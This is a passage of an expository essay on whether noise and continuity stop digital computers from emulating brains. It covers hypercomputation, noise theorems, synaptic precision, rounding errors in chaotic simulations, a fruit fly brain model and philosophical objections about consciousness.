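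A weight could hold the answers to any list of yes-or-no questions in this way, so networks given exponential time have unbounded computational power, as Siegelmann and Sontag found. There are $2^n$ binary inputs of length $n$, and reading a table that long takes exponentially many steps. If the number of steps can grow only as a power of the input's length, the network can't read far enough into the table to answer every question, though it can still answer some that no Turing machine can.

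Each doubling also doubles any error in the weight. To read the thousandth digit, the network needs a weight accurate to about one part in $10^{301}$. Ulmann and colleagues call this kind of hypercomputation an artifact of unphysical assumptions and write that it disappears once the computation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances.

### Computing with noise

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied systems that move in steps through a bounded range of continuous states, with random noise shifting the state at each step. Each system reads a sequence of inputs and gives a yes-or-no verdict, which must be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. They proved that, under mild conditions on the noise, a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states, can recognise anything that such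 a system can. This holds even if the noise is tiny, the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the computing time is unlimited.

This is roughly because noise blurs two states that are very close together, so they lead to nearly the same probabilities for everything that happens afterwards. Nothing the system does later can reliably separate them, and a bounded range has room for only finitely many distinguishable states.

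A finite automaton is a discrete-state machine in Turing's sense. So for tasks of this kind, a noisy continuous system can't reliably do anything beyond the reach of every discrete-state machine. The theorem also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, including a model that records the exact times of up to 15 spikes per neuron in each 30-millisecond window. It doesn't imply that brains are weaker than real computers, because a real computer has limited storage and is also a finite automaton. But the theorem applies only to yes-or-no answers about sequences of inputs, and the automaton that matches a given system might be far too large to build.

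### How many bits a noisy value carries

Shannon's theory of communication gives a way to put numbers on the effect of noise. If a continuous value has a limited average strength and suffers noise that follows a bell curve, it can carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits, where $S$ is the variance of the signal and $N$ that of the noise. A ratio of 15 gives two bits, enough to choose among four possibilities, and a ratio of a million gives about ten. An infinitely precise value would need no noise at all.

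Turing's capacitor had a signal of 100 volts and noise below a ten-millionth of a volt, so it could in principle hold about 30 bits, though he used it to store only one. Neurons are much noisier. If the signal in a neuron's voltage had a standard deviation of 10 millivolts (an invented figure), the noise that London and colleagues calculated would limit each reading to between 1.3 and 2.2 bits.

Synapses, the connections between neurons, seem to hold somewhat more. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how precisely a brain sets their strength. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus about six thousandths of a millimetre across from electron microscope images. Many synapses there sit on spines, small bulbs on the receiving branch of a neuron, and bigger spines go with stronger synapses. In a few places,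 the same incoming fibre contacts two spines on the same branch. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain controls it.

In 17 such pairs from three rats, the spines were nearly the same size. Their typical variation was 8.3% of the mean, while spines in general ranged over a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues then asked how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring ones apart 69% of the time:

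$$\frac{\ln 60}{\ln(1+2\times 0.083\times 1.015)}\approx 26$$

That corresponds to 4.7 bits per synapse. They present 26 as a minimum, because errors in the reconstruction may have exaggerated the differences. The brain cannot recover such a precise value from a single spike, because a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter. At a synapse that responds to one spike in ten, averaging out the randomness takes about 1,300 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second.

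Other estimates are similar or lower. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the hippocampal data by a different method and reports 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, which covers several mammals, gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states. Spine size varies smoothly, so synapses do not come in 26 fixed sizes in the way that Turing's wheel has three positions. But a few binary digits are enough to record the differences that these methods can detect.

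### The case for non-computable brains

Some researchers still think brains can do things that no Turing machine can. In *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, Siegelmann (2003) argues that a natural model of neural computing leads to hypercomputation, starting from the fact that the brain encodes information in physical variables such as membrane voltages and firing rates. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. They emphasise that large groups of neurons produce electromagnetic fields, which in turn influence the neurons.

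There is a good case that the nervous system could use uncomputable numbers. Programs are countable, so computable numbers are too, and a number chosen at random from a continuous range is almost certainly not computable. If the strength of a synapse is a real number, it would be strange if that number were computable. Noise need not destroy the information in the synapse's strength. The tosses of a biased coin are random, but the proportion of heads gradually approaches the bias, and with enough tosses one could learn the bias to as many digits as one wanted.

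Estimating the bias precisely takes too many tosses. Each further binary digit takes about four times as many, so 50 digits take around $10^{30}$, which at a thousand tosses a second would last far longer than the age of the universe. The bias would also have to stay fixed throughout, whereas synapses change with use. Even a perfectly stable synapse with an uncomputable strength would probably be useless, because its digits would not encode the answer to any problem the brain faced. In the networks of Siegelmann and Sontag, the weights are assumed to encode the right answers, and it is hard to see how evolution or learning could set the three-hundredth digit of a synapse's strength.

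The theorem of Maass and Orponen would not apply to a noise-free physical quantity that affected behaviour. The measurements of voltages and synapses don't suggest that such a quantity exists, and anyone who appeals to electromagnetic fields would have to show that the fields are noise-free too.

### Rounding below the noise

Even if brains compute nothing that a digital computer can't, rounding errors still grow in a sensitive system. Noise changes what this growth means. Suppose that at each step a continuous system adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of its values. A computer runs the same equations and adds random numbers of the same kind, but rounding shifts each value by up to $d$. An observer who sees every value, and has to say whether the record came from the system or the computer, will be right with a probability of at most

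$$\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2s}\right)$$

where $n$ counts every value at every step and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the rounding error is a thousandth of the noise, a single value gives the observer a 50.02% chance, hardly better than a coin toss. With a million values the chance rises to 69%, but three more decimal digits of precision bring it back to 50.02%.

This limit holds however sensitive the system is, because the system amplifies its own noise as much as the rounding error. The computer's record will soon differ from what the system would have produced, but so would a second run of the system itself. An interrogator who sees only typed answers has less information than this observer and so can't do better. The calculation assumes that the computer has the right equations and the right kind of noise, because more digits can't correct an error in either.

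## Digital brain emulation and the question of consciousness

Someone may want a digital copy of a brain to predict exactly what that brain will do next, to behave as the brain typically does, or to have a mind as the brain does. In Turing's reply, a machine need only give the right sort of answer, so the reply supports only the claim that a digital copy could behave as the brain typically does.

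Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain and simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) do not require an emulation to predict the brain's behaviour exactly, because even three connected neurons can be chaotic, and a copy that starts out slightly wrong will soon diverge from the original. They require instead that it stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. To count as a copy of an individual, its activity must also resemble that brain's more than any other's. They list conscious experience as a separate criterion and say little about it.

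### One neuron, a tenth of a millisecond at a time

A digital simulation of a neuron has to replace smooth change with steps. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a standard simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, to simulate a fruit fly's brain. With time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts, their equations are

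$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{g-(v+52)}{20},\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=-\frac{g}{5}.$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, which leaks back towards a resting level of −52, and $g$ is the input from other neurons, which fades faster. A spike arriving through one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 to $g$. If $v$ reaches −45, the neuron fires and $v$ returns to −52.

Suppose spikes arrive through 161 synapses at once while the neuron is at rest, so that $g$ jumps to 44.275. Take a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, chosen here for illustration. The simplest method treats both rates of change as constant during the step:

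$$v = -52+0.1\times\frac{44.275}{20}=-51.779$$

$$g = 44.275-0.1\times\frac{44.275}{5}=43.390$$

The computer then repeats the calculation from the new values, which brings $v$ to −51.563, and so on. At the 88th step $v$ just passes −45 and the simulated neuron fires.

The simulated neuron should not have fired. In the exact solution to these equations, the voltage peaks at about −45.03 millivolts and falls back without a spike. An error of three hundredths of a millivolt has made the difference between a full impulse and none, so the objection's premise about small errors is true of this model. With a step of 0.01 milliseconds, the simulated neuron correctly does not fire, but some other input will be close enough to the threshold to cause the wrong result at that step size too.

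Rounding matters much less than the time step, because an ordinary 64-bit number stores a voltage of this size to within a hundred-trillionth of a millivolt. Both errors are tiny compared with the few millivolts of noise that London and colleagues calculated for rat cortex. With roughly that much noise, a real neuron this close to its threshold would fire on some occasions and not on others. A simulation that includes the noise therefore needs to fire about as often as the neuron does, and a shift of 0.03 millivolts would hardly change how often it fires.

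### How the roadmap answers the analog objection

Sandberg and Bostrom call the doubt that a digital computer could emulate an analog brain "surprisingly common" and give much the same answer as Turing. A digital approximation can be as fine as one likes, since each extra binary digit halves the gap between neighbouring values. Sixteen digits over a 200-millivolt range give values 3 microvolts apart. The background noise in electrical recordings from brain tissue is tens of microvolts, so they see no need for much finer steps. Because of noise, they also doubt that brains could use hypercomputation. They rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need analog computation, but say the problem would be profound if it did, because engineers would have to build analog hardware.

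Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap depends less on precision than on scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail, the larger and slower processes no longer depend on exactly what the smaller and faster ones are doing. A computer's logic has this property, because one can follow its binary digits without tracking the currents that carry them. Turbulence doesn't, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains are like turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, taken before anyone could test the answer, most participants guessed that the right level lay somewhere between simulating spikes and synapses and simulating the concentrations of chemicals within parts of cells.

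A failure of scale separation wouldn't prove the continuity objection right, though, because a simulation that followed every molecule would still be digital. Such a simulation would fail because nobody could collect the data or afford the computer.

### When rounding changes the averages

The reply so far assumes that rounding errors change the path of a sensitive system but not what it typically does. This assumption can be false. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied a system whose state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies $x$ by a constant $\beta$ and drops the whole-number part of the result.

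With $\beta=2$ the simulation fails completely. For nearly every starting value, the true system spends equal time in all parts of the interval, so $x$ averages one half. In binary, however, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. A computer that starts from 0.1011 goes to 0.011, 0.11, 0.1 and then 0, where it stays. Storing more digits only delays this. The computer's long-run average is therefore 0, even though it does no rounding after the first step.

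Other values of $\beta$ give errors that are harder to notice. A computer has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and the resulting cycles may be a poor sample of the true behaviour. With 32-bit numbers and $\beta=3/2$, Boghosian and colleagues found only ten cycles among about a billion possible starting values, the longest with 11,050 steps. For $\beta=4/3$, some long-run averages were wrong by 14%. They concluded that extra precision would not fix the problem and that it probably affects simulations of turbulence and molecules too.

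Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) later narrowed this conclusion in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*. They found that higher precision improved the results for every $\beta$ they tested between 1 and 2. Doubling and other even multipliers were special cases, because they generate no new rounding errors. Rounding up or down at random also helped, because it kept pushing the simulation out of its cycles. Random rounding with 32-bit numbers did about as well as 64-bit arithmetic, but with 16-bit numbers it made the results worse, because most runs reached exactly 0 and stayed there.

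They also tried a simple model of weather-like waves, the Lorenz 1996 system, in which one can choose the number of variables. Using only 16-bit numbers, they searched for the longest cycle:

| Variables | Longest cycle found (steps) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6,756 |
| 5 | 294,995 |
| 9 | 32,930,252,532 |

If that growth continued, a system with a million variables would take around $10^{100,000}$ steps to repeat. In this system, 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic gave practically the same long-run statistics, but adding variables improved them.

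The newest work is less reassuring about simple systems. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed every possible starting value through four one-variable systems. Rounding often sends two different values to the same next value, and their paths then never separate. In one system, fewer than a million of about a billion states were still reachable after 100 steps. Averages therefore improved at first and then got worse. In that system, the average was most accurate after 95 steps, when its error was about 200 times smaller than its eventual error. An extra binary digit of precision did not always help either, as the eventual error was 0.016 with 23 digits and 0.097 with 24.

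Ah-Weng and Coveney recommend averaging over many short runs instead of one long one. That is good advice for a physicist who wants an average, but an emulated person meant to live for years can't be restarted every few seconds.

Still, these results are not a reliable guide to brains. The systems that failed worst have one variable and no noise, while the fly model has two variables for each of its 127,400 neurons. Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that having many variables may explain why low-precision weather and climate models do well. Noise should also help. Adding a random disturbance of about a thousandth at every doubling step supplies new digits on the right as old ones leave on the left, so the number never settles permanently at 0.

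The results show that tiny errors do not guarantee correct statistics. The time step also needs checking, since *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) recounts work from 1991 in which large steps suppressed real chaos and made the system falsely appear stable. Anyone running an emulation can halve the step, increase the numerical precision and see whether its typical behaviour changes. Unchanged behaviour would be encouraging but not decisive. As Klöwer and colleagues say of large simulations, high-precision and low-precision runs may agree with each other while it remains unclear how far both are from the continuous system. A brain simulation can also be checked against the animal.

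### The fruit fly

Shiu and colleagues made that comparison for two behaviours, feeding and grooming the antennae. They took the wiring of an adult fly's central brain, which has about 50 million synapses, from electron microscope images, and used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Every neuron followed the equations given above. The only adjustable number was the strength per synapse.

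When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

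Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis. In the test of 106 types, guessing "no extension" every time would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. Excluding that test, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84%.

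The model's failures are more informative about continuity. In the model no neuron fires without input, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own does nothing, whereas in a fly it may silence a neighbour that was already active. The model also omits neuropeptides and other chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. One type of neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the simulation. When the team blocked, only in Usnea neurons, a gene needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that the simulation failed here because it lacks neuropeptides. The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons and the direct electrical connections between them.

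These are all gaps in the data or the equations. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model may get precise timing wrong, but they don't trace any failed prediction to its use of discrete steps. The simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it, so it also falls short of Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for a functional brain emulation, which should produce basic states such as sleep and waking. The model is therefore evidence that a crude digital simulation can get particular circuits right, but it provides little evidence about whether a digital fly would behave like a fly all day.

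Few people work on closing these gaps. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated directly to brain emulation, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping fields. Their report leaves out questions of consciousness.

### A perfect copy with no mind

Even if a digital copy behaved just as the original person would, one could still deny that it feels anything. The argument from noise doesn't rebut this denial, because it concerns what an observer could detect, and experience may not be detectable in this way.

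This denial does not require believing that minds are more than computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, points out that someone can hold that the right computation produces consciousness and still rule out digital machines, if they think that computation has to be analog or a mixture of analog and digital. Anyone who takes this position has to explain what the continuous computation contributes that a digital version with errors well below the noise would lack.

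In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers popularised an argument against the view that digital parts can't support experience. In the thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with digital chips that respond as the neurons did. If the view is right, the person's experience must fade or vanish during the replacement. Yet the person would still describe vivid colours and sharp pains, because the chips send the same signals to the mouth. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. This counts against the view but doesn't refute it, because opponents can accept that the person would be wrong, since the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not any experience remains.

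### Loudness and binary digits

Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI consciousness*, give a reason to think that the kind of code matters. Their argument is conditional on panpsychism, the view that experience, or something that experience is built from, is present in the basic parts of the physical world. They observe that as a sound gets stronger, neurons fire faster and the sound seems louder. The three magnitudes rise together, which makes their relation analog in Maley's sense.

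Arvan and Maley argue that if panpsychism is true, a brain must combine tiny physical magnitudes, each with its bit of experience, so that the whole forms a coherent experience such as loudness. In a digital computer, the physical magnitudes don't grow in step with the loudness they represent. When a stored loudness goes from 7 to 8, for example, its binary code changes from 0111 to 1000, so the number of 1s falls from three to one. They conclude that a digital computer may be incapable of coherent experience.

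Even for a panpsychist, this argument counts more against binary codes than against discrete machines. On Maley's own account, an analog representation may move in steps, like an hourglass filled with marbles. A chip could store loudness by switching on seven cells for 7 and eight for 8, so that the number of active cells rose with the loudness even though each cell was either on or off. Also, the fact that loudness rises with firing rate in people doesn't show that feeling loudness requires some physical quantity to rise in the same way. *Non-analogical panpsychism*, a reply to Arvan and Maley, defends the possibility that a panpsychist can attribute consciousness to AI.

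### The right kind of matter

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru give continuity a different role in their theory of "biological computationalism", published in December 2025. They accept that brains compute but think the usual idea of computation fits them badly. Writing for Research in Estonia (2026), Milinkovic describes biological computation as a hybrid of discrete events, such as spikes, and continuous dynamics. They add that its levels, unlike software and hardware, can't be cleanly separated, and that the need to save energy shapes it throughout.

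Biological computationalism counts against a digital copy because it treats the brain's physical properties as part of the computation itself. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarises the theory as saying that brains perform continuous-valued computations because of the fluid material they are made of. On this view, a program that reproduces the results leaves out some of what made the process conscious. SciTechDaily's *The Brain’s Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* describes the task as "identifying the right kind of computing matter" instead of finding the right program.

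Being a hybrid isn't much of an obstacle by itself, since the fly model already combines separate spikes with smoothly varying voltages and calculates both digitally. The claim about inseparable levels is more serious, because it contradicts the scale separation on which Sandberg and Bostrom rely. If Milinkovic and Aru are right about it, emulations may behave wrongly. But an emulation that behaves wrongly fails as an imitation, so it isn't a case of a perfect copy without a mind. If a copy did behave perfectly, any detail it omitted would evidently not have been needed for behaviour, and Milinkovic and Aru would have to give a separate reason for thinking it necessary for experience. Energy use might be such a reason, but it would be a reason to care about metabolism rather than continuity.

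### Who decides what counts as a state?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Alexander Lerchner bases an objection on an idea close to Turing's remark that everything really moves continuously. Lerchner argues that symbolic computation is a description of matter, not something that happens in it independently, and that it needs an experiencing agent to "alphabetize continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states". On this view, computation can't produce minds because it already depends on one, so a computer running a brain emulation would simulate consciousness without having any.

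Brains and computers are both continuous physical objects, and Lerchner's argument doesn't depend on brains being continuous and computers discrete. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of what it is physically made of, not because of the program it runs.

The premise is clearly right in part, because nothing in a capacitor makes +100 volts mean 1 rather than 0, and engineers could swap the labels without changing the machine. It is much less clear that the states themselves depend on anyone's description. A circuit that gives the same output for 99.9 volts as for 100, and a different one for −100, does so whether or not anyone observes it. This behavior is causal, and an emulation could copy the brain's causal pattern even if nobody had ever assigned meanings to its digits.

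Lerchner can reply that a pattern of causes is still an abstraction and that experience needs a particular physical material. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that people choose the labels. Calling a neuron "firing" or "silent" also sorts a continuous voltage into two states, and we don't infer from this that a spike depends on an observer.
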